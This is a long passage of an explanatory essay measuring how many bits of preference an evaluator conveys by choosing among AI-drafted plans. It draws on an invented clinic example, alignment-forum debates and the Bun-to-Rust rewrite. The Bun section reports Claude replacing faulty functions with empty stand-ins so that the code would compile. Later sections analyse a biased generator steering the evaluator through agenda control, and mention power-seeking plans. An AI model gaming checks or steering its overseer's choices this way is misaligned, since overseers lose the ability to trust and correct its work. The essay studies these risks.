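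## How many bits a plan needs from its evaluator

In the invented clinic example, the manager's pick of one plan in eight carries at most 3 bits, or about 0.6 bits if she finds the best plan half the time. Whether that is enough depends on how many bits the plan needs from her. At least four methods can measure a plan's size, and they give very different answers.

| Measure | Size of the invented clinic's plan | When it applies |
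|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | about 3,600 bits | Storing or sending the exact words |
| Unpredictability given the instructions | roughly 45 to 1,240 bits | Finding how much the drafts can vary |
| Decisions that matter to the evaluator | 50 bits, of which 38 are open | Specifying a plan from scratch |
| Rarity of acceptable plans | 1.4 to 38 bits, depending on the generator | Selecting among drafts |

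### The length of the text

A 600-word plan has about 3,600 characters if each word takes five letters and a space. English carries about 1 bit per character, so the text comes to about 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes.

The 1-bit figure goes back to Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a passage. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and lists later estimates as high as 1.77. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model instead of people to predict 925 Reddit stories one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The stories averaged 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports less, 0.74 bits for GPT-5's prose and 0.77 for human prose,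 after removing punctuation and capital letters. At 0.74 bits, the plan would come to about 2,700 bits.

No single number of bits per character fits every text, though. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that web text keeps getting more predictable as a model reads further into it, for at least 10,000 characters. Poems took more bits per character than web text or Wikipedia articles.

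Text can be long without containing anything the evaluator cares about, so comparing three bits with 3,600, much as Drexler's commenter did, can make the three bits look more inadequate than they are. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) gives an extreme case in which an AI proves a theorem without help, and a user supplies a string of random characters for it to copy out after the proof. A measure that scores the whole text will credit the user with nearly all the bits in the string, although the user contributed nothing to the proof. Similarly, a reference code of 20 random letters would add 20 × 4.7 = 94 bits to the clinic plan, almost twice as many as all 25 decisions combined.

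### Unpredictability given the instructions

The manager's instructions make part of the plan predictable. The second measure is the entropy that remains, meaning how uncertain the text is to someone who knows both the instructions and the generator.

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured the entropy of whole outputs from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each task, they drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts and added up the model's uncertainty at every token, including its uncertainty about whether to stop. They prove that the average of these sums is the entropy of the whole output. For models trained to follow instructions, this entropy was 655 to 1,287 bits for a story but only 23 to 182 bits for a piece of code.

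The outputs had different lengths, so the table below converts the results to bits per token and then scales them to a plan of 800 tokens, or 3,600 characters at 4.5 characters per token.

| Kind of text | Bits per token | Bits for 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.06–0.34 | 45–280 |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.21–0.82 | 170–650 |
| Stories | 1.15–1.55 | 920–1,240 |

A clinic plan is probably less predictable than code and more predictable than a story. These were small models, and a larger model's output might be either more or less predictable.

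Post-training accounts for some of this predictability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that post-training cuts the effective number of choices at each token by a factor of two to five. At the start of an output, the number can fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.26. The total entropy of an output doesn't always fall, because post-training can also make outputs longer. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the entropy of one model's stories rose by 29%.

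This measure puts an upper limit on how much the drafts can differ in substance. The text determines the decisions, so the decisions can't be more uncertain than the text. A generator whose plans had only 23 bits of unpredictability couldn't spread its drafts evenly over the clinic's 38 bits of open decisions.

*On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) compared people's ratings of stories and news summaries with how improbable each text was under the model. The texts people rated highest were about as improbable as the model's average output, while the worst-rated ones were often more probable. So a good text need not be unusually probable or improbable, even if few of the generator's drafts are good.

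### Decisions and rarity

The third measure covers the decisions that matter to the evaluator. For the invented clinic, it gives 50 bits, 38 of them open. That is how much the manager would have to convey to someone who had no idea what she wanted, so it doesn't account for what the generator already knows about clinics.

The fourth measure takes that knowledge into account. If a share f of the generator's drafts would be acceptable to the evaluator, the rarity of acceptable plans is

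R = −log₂ f

bits. If half the drafts are acceptable, the rarity is 1 bit, and if one in 1,024 is acceptable, it is 10 bits.

Rarity is the right measure for selection because it determines how many drafts the evaluator has to read. Suppose two generators write clinic plans of the same length that settle the same 25 decisions, but half of the first generator's drafts are acceptable and only one in 1,000 of the second's. The manager will read an average of 2 drafts from the first generator and 1,000 from the second to find an acceptable one. The text and decision measures are the same for both generators, so they can't predict this difference.

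Rarity also equals the shift in the distribution of plans, measured by KL divergence, from approving the first acceptable draft. Any procedure that always ends with an acceptable plan must shift the distribution at least this much, because it has to raise the probability of an acceptable plan from f to 1.

Pass measures the value of a prompt in a similar way. In the simplest version, a prompt is worth b bits if it makes a given output 2ᵇ times as likely. In a second version, the model can make up for a missing prompt by thinking longer, and it typically needs 2ᵇ times as many tokens to reproduce the output. Similarly, if the manager leaves a preference worth b bits out of her instructions, she may need 2ᵇ times as many drafts to select from. Pass also stresses that the result depends on what counts as the output. For the clinic, the output should be the whole set of plans the manager would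 accept, because requiring one exact text would again count all the bits needed to specify its phrasing.

Rarity can be low in practice. Claude Code users approved 61% of plans. If those were exactly the acceptable plans, the rarity was log₂(1/0.61) ≈ 0.7 bits. The true figure could be higher, because users may have approved plans with faults they didn't notice, or lower, because they may have rejected some acceptable plans.

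The manager could estimate f by judging fresh drafts one at a time, but a small sample can't measure high rarities precisely. If she judged eight and rejected them all, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that f is below 31%, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. The rarity would then be at least 1.7 bits, but she couldn't tell whether it was 2 bits or 38.

### Nineteen open decisions

For the invented clinic, suppose the generator follows all the manager's instructions and gets each of the 19 open decisions right with probability p, independently of the others. If she accepts only plans that get all 19 right, then f = p¹⁹ and the rarity is 19 × log₂(1/p).

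| Chance of getting each decision right | Bits per decision | Bits selection must supply | Average drafts until one is acceptable | Chance that at least one of eight is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 6.1 | 69 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 524,288 | 0.0015% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 38 | 275 billion | 1 in 34 billion |

Selection has to supply all 38 bits only when the generator guesses at random among the four options, as in the last row. If the generator is right 95% of the time, selection has to supply only 1.4 bits. Eight drafts will then almost always include an acceptable one, though the manager still has to recognise it.

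Small differences in the generator matter a great deal because errors compound across decisions. A fall from 95% to 80% per decision raises the average number of drafts she needs from fewer than 3 to 69. At 80%, she would need about 207 drafts to be 95% sure of getting at least one that is acceptable.

The manager's standards matter too. If she would accept a plan with up to two wrong decisions, the rarity at 80% falls from 6.1 bits to 2.1, because 24% of drafts now qualify:

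0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 171 × 0.8¹⁷ × 0.2² ≈ 0.014 + 0.068 + 0.154 ≈ 0.24

There are 171 ways to choose two decisions out of 19. At 50%, the same tolerance lowers the rarity from 19 bits to 11.4, which is still about one in 2,700 drafts.

### Correlated errors

Errors in a real plan are unlikely to be independent. If a plan is based on the false assumption that the clinic is in a large city, its booking rules, staffing and text reminders might all be wrong. The effect on the number of drafts needed depends on whether the same errors recur across drafts.

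Suppose half of the generator's drafts rest on a good understanding of the clinic and get each decision right 95% of the time, while the other half get each one right 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but now f = (0.95¹⁹ + 0.65¹⁹)/2 ≈ 0.19. The rarity is 2.4 bits, and the manager needs about 5 drafts instead of 69. Clustering helps her because more of the errors fall in drafts she would have rejected anyway.

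Now suppose the generator understands half of all clinics well and misunderstands the other half in every draft. The average accuracy is still 80%, and 19% of drafts across all clinics are still acceptable. But a manager whose clinic the generator understands needs 2.7 drafts on average to get an acceptable one, while a manager whose clinic it misunderstands needs about 3,600. The overall average is about 1,800. Writing more drafts helps much less when they all start from the same misunderstanding than when each one is a fresh attempt to understand the clinic.

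A generator may also have trouble with particular decisions. If it is right 95% of the time on 15 of them and only about 24% of the time on the other 4, its average accuracy is still 80%, but the rarity rises to 9.4 bits.

| Pattern of errors (80% right on average) | Share of acceptable drafts | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.4% | 69 |
| Half of the drafts much better than the rest | 19% | 5 |
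| Half of the clinics much better understood than the rest | 19% | 1,800 |
| Four decisions much harder than the rest | 0.15% | 680 |
| One decision wrong in every draft | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row covers cases like the unwanted missed-appointment fee, which appears in every draft but might be removed by one sentence in the manager's instructions. The studies cited earlier found that ten answers from a leading model often include only two to four different ones. This suggests that shared errors are common, although the studies measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were wrong.

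### Seven bits or thirty-three

Much of the disagreement about selecting plans is about how much the rarity of good plans matters. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, retells a conversation with John Wentworth about asking an AI for plans to cure cancer. Wentworth argued that most possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve gaining power in ways hostile to human values. A person who checked the plans carefully would therefore have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth thought many people instead imagine that about half of 100 such plans would be reasonable.

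LessWrong's page *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* records the argument that followed between Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site. Steinhardt didn't see why it mattered whether 1% of plans were good or 0.00000001%. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can combine that judgment with an optimiser and find good plans even if they are rare. He saw producing enough bits as the main difficulty. The two cases need about 7 and 33 bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 and log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2), which he didn't consider a clear qualitative difference. He would be surprised if people could get to 50 bits and then hit a fundamental obstacle.

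Habryka asked how this would work if evaluating a plan meant thinking about its consequences for ten hours. Steinhardt suggested training a reward model on the person's judgments, then using reinforcement learning to find plans that the model scores highly. He thought current versions of this technique could easily supply 33 bits.

Habryka replied that he would need to sample 10⁸ plans to expect one he approved of, which at ten hours each would take about 100,000 years. But Steinhardt's smaller percentage is one plan in 10¹⁰, so the evaluations would take 10¹¹ hours, or about 11 million years.

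He also doubted that good plans were rare by chance. A Go program might beat an expert program once in 100,000 games, but that doesn't mean anyone can turn it into one that wins half the time. It loses for a structural reason, and an AI might produce bad plans for a structural reason too. Habryka thought Steinhardt's claim was too strong in general, since people can easily check answers to many problems that they can't easily solve.

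Steinhardt answered that the estimate of 100,000 years assumed that all the bad plans were indistinguishable. In practice, people would compare plans and move towards the better ones. He cited an earlier experiment that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Asking only whether each attempt succeeded would have taught the robot nothing for a long time, but people could say which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Evaluators could also mark which part of a plan was bad, and very capable systems might predict a person's verdicts without many examples.

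He agreed, however, that 33 bits was far too optimistic. He gave even odds that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, but expected any obstacle beyond 100 bits to be one of engineering or cost. Habryka accepted that comparisons would help, but said they changed the problem, and he still didn't expect to get 33 bits in a reasonable time from ten-hour evaluations. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback on how a plan works, but he wasn't hopeful that anyone would work out how to give it.

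### What the rarity measure supports

The rarity measure supports Steinhardt's way of counting, but it gives only the number of bits. Steinhardt and Habryka disagreed about how much work the evaluator must do for each bit. If she approves or rejects unrelated plans, the work doubles with every added bit, as Habryka said. If she compares plans and the generator improves after each comparison, the work could grow in proportion to the number of bits.

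At 80% accuracy a comparison carries 0.28 bits. Assuming that each one takes ten hours and none of its information goes to waste, the two methods compare as follows:

| Bits needed | Approving or rejecting unrelated plans | Comparing plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 1,000 hours | about 240 hours |
| 33.2 | 100 billion hours | about 1,200 hours |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰² hours | about 36,000 hours |
| 100,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰⁴ hours | about 3.6 million hours |

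On these assumptions, one person working full time (2,000 hours a year) would take about seven months to provide 33 bits. Steinhardt's range of 1,000 to 100,000 bits would take 18 to 1,800 person-years. The lower end would be expensive but possible for a large organisation. Real comparisons would convey less useful information, because some of what they reveal about the evaluator's preferences won't help the generator write better plans.

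Comparisons also depend on whether a partly right plan is recognisably better than a worse one. In the invented clinic, a generator that gets each open decision right half the time produces drafts with about 5 to 14 of the 19 decisions right. The manager can prefer a draft with 12 to one with 9, even though she would reject both, and the generator can build on the better one. This favours Steinhardt's position. But if a plan fails completely unless all its parts are right, and a failed plan gives no sign of how close it came, the evaluator learns nothing about how to succeed from comparing two failures and must again wait for a rare success. Habryka's structural reason would have the same effect if it spoiled every draft equally.

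Another commenter, JBlack, pointed out that evaluators sometimes approve bad plans. If 1% of plans are good, and an evaluator approves every good plan and one bad plan in 128, then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/128) ≈ 56% of approved plans will be good. If only one plan in 10 billion is good, about one in 78 million approved plans will be good. Steinhardt replied that an error rate of 1 in 128 would limit people to 7 bits only if they couldn't recheck their answers or combine several sources of information. Five independent checks with that error rate would approve one bad plan in 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, so 77% of approved plans would be good even if only one plan in 10 billion were good.

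JBlack replied that the checks wouldn't be independent. Suppose one bad plan in 1,000 has a flaw that every check misses. If 1% of plans are good, about 91% of approved plans can still be good, given enough checks. If only one in 10 billion is good, at most one approved plan in 10 million will be, no matter how many checks the evaluator adds. Getting from 7 bits to 33 would then require a better generator or a check that detects the flaw, because more checks of the same kind can't supply the missing bits.

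## Where the rest of the plan comes from

In the invented clinic example, the manager's instructions and her choice of one plan from eight supply only part of the plan's 50 bits, so the generator has to supply the rest.

| Source | If she always finds the best plan | If she finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | 12 | 12 |
| Her choice | 3 | 0.6 |
| The generator | 50 − 12 − 3 = 35 | 50 − 12 − 0.6 = 37.4 |

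The generator supplies 70% to 75% of the plan's content. If we instead measure her choice by how far it moves the plan (1.74 bits, or 0.32 with errors), the generator's contribution rises slightly, to between 36.3 and 37.7 bits.

The remaining 35 bits of the plan can still be right. If the generator gets each open decision right 95% of the time, selection has to supply only 1.4 bits. But the manager is then relying on whatever made the generator right, and that has several sources.

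### What the generator draws on

One source is chance. A model usually picks each word partly at random, which is why eight drafts written from the same instructions differ at all. Suppose that seven in eight of the invented clinic's drafts deal with missed appointments by text message and one in eight by a fee. The entropy of that decision is 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits. Four equally likely options would have had 2 bits, so the generator's training and context have settled 1.46 bits and left 0.54 to chance. If all 19 open decisions follow this pattern independently, the account becomes:

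| Source | Working | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| The generator's training and context | 19 × 1.46 | 27.7 |
| Her choice | | 0.6 to 3 |
| Chance | 19 × 0.54, minus her choice | 7.3 to 9.7 |

Her choice can settle only those parts of the plan that chance would otherwise have settled. She can pick a plan with a fee over one with a text message, but she can't pick one with a phone call, because no draft includes one.

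The largest source is probably pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text one token at a time. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), each token offers about 3 bits of new information for most of this training. For the invented clinic, the relevant text would be what clinics, software companies and health services have written about appointments. Drafts will therefore tend to follow common practice, which may not suit an unusual clinic.

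People who compared answers during post-training also influence the plan. If they made 100,000 comparisons at 80% accuracy, those would carry about 28,000 bits, or 0.28 bits each. The hypothetical manager would need about 47,000 choices at 0.6 bits each to convey as much. Few of the post-training comparisons would have concerned appointments, but the raters' general taste for short, confident plans could still affect the plans she sees.

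Personal context, such as her files and past conversations, is closer to her preferences because much of it came from her. But it can be out of date or concern a different situation.

Facts and tests can settle other decisions. For example, a generator with access to the invented clinic's records could test a schedule on last year's bookings.

Automated critics can read far more drafts than the manager can, and they may have rejected many before she sees any. By the earlier formula, a critic that picks the best of 1,000 drafts shifts the plan by up to 8.5 bits, nearly five times the 1.74 bits from a perfect pick among eight. If the critic's standards differ from hers, it may discard the plans she would have liked best.

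These sources overlap, so the number of bits assigned to each depends on the order of counting. If the pretraining text and the earlier raters' choices both make text reminders more likely, the bits they share are assigned to whichever is counted first.

### Sixty-five bits in one image

The essayist Gwern drew up a similar account for a real image in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. Gwern used the image generator Midjourney to make the image, a staring eye in a jar, for a website's error page. The account covers only what the user contributed.

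| Input | Working | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of earlier images | log₂ 9,000 | 13 |
| Reference image for the style | one of fewer than 1,000 | 9 |
| Text prompt | 40 characters × 0.5 bits | 20 |
| Selection | up to 10 rounds of picking one image in four, 2 bits each | 20 |
| Repainting a flawed area | one ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Method of enlargement | one of two | 1 |
| Total | | 65 |

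Choosing among plans supplies less than a third of the total, even with up to ten rounds. In the hypothetical clinic, the manager's single choice supplies at most 3 of the 15 bits that come from her.

The figures are rough. Recalculating the logarithms gives 13.1 bits for the ratings, 10.0 for the style reference and 3.2 for one area in nine, which raises the total to about 67. The ratings could also carry far more than 13.1 bits. That is enough to identify one item among about 9,000, but 9,000 separate choices between two images could carry up to 9,000 bits about someone's taste. It's hard to say how many of those bits would be relevant to a picture of an eye in a jar.

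Gwern estimates that the image contains about six times as much information from its maker as a typical blog illustration, but took perhaps 100 times the effort. Much of that effort went into rejecting images that were malformed or missed the point. Gwern suggests that a perfect model could reach the same image in fewer than 30 choices among four options. Each choice supplies 2 bits, so 65 bits would take 33 choices. The estimate therefore assumes that some of the listed bits are unnecessary.

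### A program that specified its own replacement

Sometimes an existing document supplies nearly everything in a plan. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and added about a million lines of code. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, directed it alone. He prepared by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to translate common patterns.

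The old program accounts for most of the difference between three hours of conversation and a million lines of code. It contained 535,496 lines, and Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that changed its behaviour as little as possible. If each line held only 5 bits that a reader couldn't guess from the rest, the old program would have supplied about 2.7 million bits, compared with at most 108,000 from three hours of conversation at 10 bits per second.

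Other sources filled gaps and caught mistakes. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change for faults without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors. Bun's existing tests then ran about 1.39 million checks on Linux.

A test run conveys less information as the program improves. At one point 972 of roughly 4,174 test files failed, and a list of which files passed could convey at most 4,174 × 0.78 ≈ 3,300 bits. Two days later only 23 failed, and the maximum was about 200 bits. The error messages would have contained more information, since they described what had gone wrong.

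Sumner steered throughout, mostly by changing the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He responded with a one-sentence instruction telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. The instruction affected work on a huge amount of code, and the problem stopped within hours.

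The tests could only settle what they covered. The new version passed all of them before Sumner adopted it, but they missed 19 known faults, mostly where similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages. The translation also copied an old indexing error, which real projects could then trigger because nobody had replaced a placeholder value. Similarly, a plan based on the invented clinic's current booking rules would copy any mistakes in them.

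### Why a few bits can steer a pretrained model

A choice that conveys a few bits of information can have a large effect when the generator can already write complete plans. This may also explain why a little feedback during training can greatly change a model's behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A reward that shows only whether an attempt succeeded carries at most 1 bit of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this limit to estimate how much information a training run can provide. One of the paper's runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could provide at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, so its limit was about 5.3 million bits.

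Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calculates that a model gains at most 1 bit from an attempt of 10,000 tokens. That is 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the 3 bits per token in pretraining, and longer attempts yield even less per token. The limit per attempt also falls when success is very rare or nearly certain. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at most 0.08 bits per attempt.

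Yet reinforcement learning works well, often after relatively few training steps. The usual explanation is that the reward's bits concern only success at the task, whereas much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is irrelevant to it. A model would still need far more bits than the reward provides to learn a language from scratch, so the explanation works only for models that already succeed some of the time.

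*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that in reinforcement learning, the features of an attempt that help it succeed repeatedly coincide with reward, while irrelevant features average out. In supervised training, where a model learns to imitate written solutions, nothing distinguishes the useful features from the irrelevant ones, so the model has to learn both.

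They tested this by limiting how much training could change a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Thinking Machines had already found that reinforcement learning worked as well when it trained only a small add-on of 3 million parameters as when it trained the whole model. Morris and colleagues shrank the add-on much further by passing a handful of trainable numbers through fixed random matrices. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

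| Parameters trained | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each produced 90,000 rewards, so an update of 208 bits captured most of the benefit of up to 90,000 bits of feedback.

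The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere, the paper uses a baseline from another study and reports 88.2% for the untrained model on the same problems and 91.8% for the version with 13 trained parameters. The results across six maths tests are more convincing. Training the 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

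Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance. All the experiments involved maths, where a program can check the answer, so the results may not carry over to plans that only a person can judge.

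The 208 bits are also useless without the original model. They work like a page number, which can be short because the book already contains the text.

### Can a short pointer specify human values?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether human values are a similar case. Some think models have already learned most of what people value from pretraining, so a short pointer could be enough to get a model to act on that understanding. Others think that picking the right pointer requires ruling out all the same alternatives, and that the bits for this must come from somewhere.

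Singling out one set of values takes the same number of bits with or without pretraining, but pretraining can supply bits much more easily than people can. At 3 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens of text contain 90 trillion bits.

In the invented clinic, suppose the generator has learned from its pretraining text about 16 equally common kinds of clinic, each with its own answers to the 19 open decisions. Spelling out all 16 sets of answers would take 16 × 38 = 608 bits. Identifying one of them takes only log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and doing so settles all 38 open bits. Both sides are partly right, because the information had to come from somewhere, but the manager had to provide only 4 bits of it. At 0.6 bits per choice, she would still need at least seven choices to provide them. If her clinic is unlike all 16, those 4 bits can only select the nearest match.

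Another argument concerns how complex human values are in the first place. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that people's values must depend on a fairly small number of features, or AI systems couldn't learn them. It relies on a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations of good behaviour are enough for a system to learn from:

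m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, γ sets how far into the future outcomes count, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for 10. The post concludes that we are "doomed" if values are as complex as the 1,000-feature case assumes. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be far more than necessary, and it doesn't account for any information the system already has about people.

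In the discussion, one commenter cited experiments in which models trained to write bad code began to behave badly in many other ways. A single direction in a model's internal activity can often control this behavior, which the commenter took as a sign that values are simple. Another replied that the direction is short only because it relies on the model's existing understanding of goodness. A model may also have a direction for elephants, but a 16-bit number wouldn't explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

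The first commenter accepted much of this but noted that the understanding must still fit inside the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that means at most about 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits. The understanding must take up much less than that, because the model also stores everything else it has learned.

The post suggests testing whether values depend on about 10 features. If they do, predictions of someone's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and much more slowly after that. The post reports no results, and even a clear result wouldn't settle the matter, because a short pointer is useful only if people can tell what it points to. A model's representation of what people value may be hard to distinguish from its representation of what raters approve of.

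### When the remainder is harmless

The rest of the plan does no harm where the generator's sources match what the evaluator wants. Nearly every clinic wants patients to receive confirmation of their bookings, so it doesn't matter that the hypothetical manager never asked for it. Mistakes also do little harm if they vary between drafts and she notices them, because she can then choose a draft without them.

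Suppose each of the generator's drafts has the same chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. If the manager can see the flaw and avoids it whenever possible, she ends up with it only when all eight candidates have it. If she can't see it, and it is unrelated to anything else she likes or dislikes, the plan she chooses is as likely to have it as any other draft.

| Drafts with the flaw | Chosen plan has it, if she can see it | Chosen plan has it, if she can't see it |
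|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing among drafts works very well against a visible flaw when half the drafts have it, but hardly at all when 99% do. Gwern had the latter problem with another image, which was supposed to show children skating on a frozen river. After many rounds of selection and variation, it still wasn't clear that they were skating, and Gwern gave up on that detail.

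A hidden flaw can even become more common if it makes a plan look better. For example, a plan for the invented clinic that leaves out the cost of evening staff will look cheaper than one that includes it. If 10% of drafts have this flaw and all of them fall in the more attractive half, they make up 20% of that half. The most attractive of eight drafts comes from that half with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%, so the chance that the chosen plan has the flaw doubles to about 20%. If the flawed drafts were exactly the most attractive tenth, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

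### The power to set the agenda

Flaws like these can survive even if the generator isn't working against the evaluator. A proposer with its own aims can also steer the result toward them. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), an agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and puts one proposal to a vote. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter doesn't control. The voters can't hold out for a better proposal, so they accept any budget that is at least as good for them as the fallback.

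The model requires only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. The calculations here also assume that spending too much is as bad as spending too little by the same amount. A voter with ideal m and a fallback q below it will accept any budget from q up to 2m − q. For example, three voters might have ideals of 20, 50 and 80, with two votes needed to pass a budget.

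| Fallback | Most that each voter accepts | Budget that results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 100, 160 | 100 |
| 30 | 30, 70, 130 | 70 |
| 40 | 40, 60, 120 | 60 |
| 50 | 50, 50, 110 | 50 |

If anyone could make proposals, the middle voter's ideal of 50 would win. With a fallback of 0, the setter gets 100, although all three voters would prefer 80. The setter can get more when the fallback is worse.

Suppose the manager of the invented clinic can keep 10, 20, 30 or 40 slots a day free for same-day patients, and wants 20. If the clinic keeps 10 free now, she would accept 30 rather than leave things as they are. If it keeps none free, she would accept 40. A generator with a strong bias towards same-day slots could put the highest number she would accept in all eight candidates and vary everything else. Her pick could still carry 3 bits, but none of them would be about same-day slots. In the model,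 she can't edit the plan or ask for another. She would lose much less if she could.

Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that the fallback matters. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposed tax, the fallback was often zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply reduced officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

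The setter's aims matter too. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. A generator without a consistent bias might likewise cause little trouble, even if it writes every candidate plan.

Repeated proposals can give a setter more power over a group. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. In their example there are four policies, and the setter likes w best, followed by x, y and z. The group starts with z, and three voters rank the policies as follows:

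| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. The setter can therefore propose y, then x, then w, and win each vote. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z, which they started with.

Ali and colleagues prove that this can work even when voters foresee the later proposals. There must be enough rounds, and for every policy except the setter's favourite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. They also note that the setter has much less power in earlier models without a final round.

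A single evaluator with consistent preferences can't cycle like this, because each plan she accepts is at least as good for her as the one before. But some raters' preferences seem to form on the spot. If the invented manager's preferences changed with the wording of each proposal, she could approve every revision and finish with a plan she would have rejected at the start.

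## Ways to get more preference through

In the invented clinic example, the manager reads eight plans in 20 minutes and conveys at most 3 bits by picking one, while specifying all of the plan's open decisions would take 38 bits. Several changes to the procedure could get more of her preferences into the plan, and some would take less of her time, but each brings a new risk.

| Procedure | Her time | Most bits conveyed | New risk |
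|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of eight plans | 20 minutes | 3 | (starting point) |
| Use a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons | none | 36,000, mostly about general taste | Plans that exploit the model's mistakes |
| Choose comparisons for their information | 5 minutes each | 1 each, or 0.28 at 80% accuracy | Pairs she can't judge well |
| Ask about each open decision | about 10 minutes | 38 | Missing questions or options |
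| Let her write instructions | about 4 minutes of typing | 38 | Forgotten topics and misreadings |
| Make the plan easier to review | varies | depends on what she notices | False confidence |

### Pooling judgments in a reward model

A reward model lets the manager benefit from comparisons that other people have already made. At 84% accuracy, each comparison carries 0.36 bits, so 100,000 of them carry at most 36,000 bits. If it took five minutes to read and compare two 600-word plans, making all the comparisons would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. But the finished model can score a new plan without taking any of the manager's time.

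Most of these bits describe people's general taste, because few of the comparisons concern appointments. Suppose those few show that 70% of clinic managers want a text message after a missed appointment, while 10% want no action, 10% a phone call and 10% a fee. The uncertainty about what this invented manager wants falls from 2 bits to 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.32 ≈ 1.36 bits, a gain of 0.64 bits. A million more comparisons would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether she is among the 70%.

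If all 19 open decisions followed this pattern, the reward model would supply about 12 of the 38 bits. The other 26 would have to come from her or from information about her clinic.

### Optimising harder than the labels support

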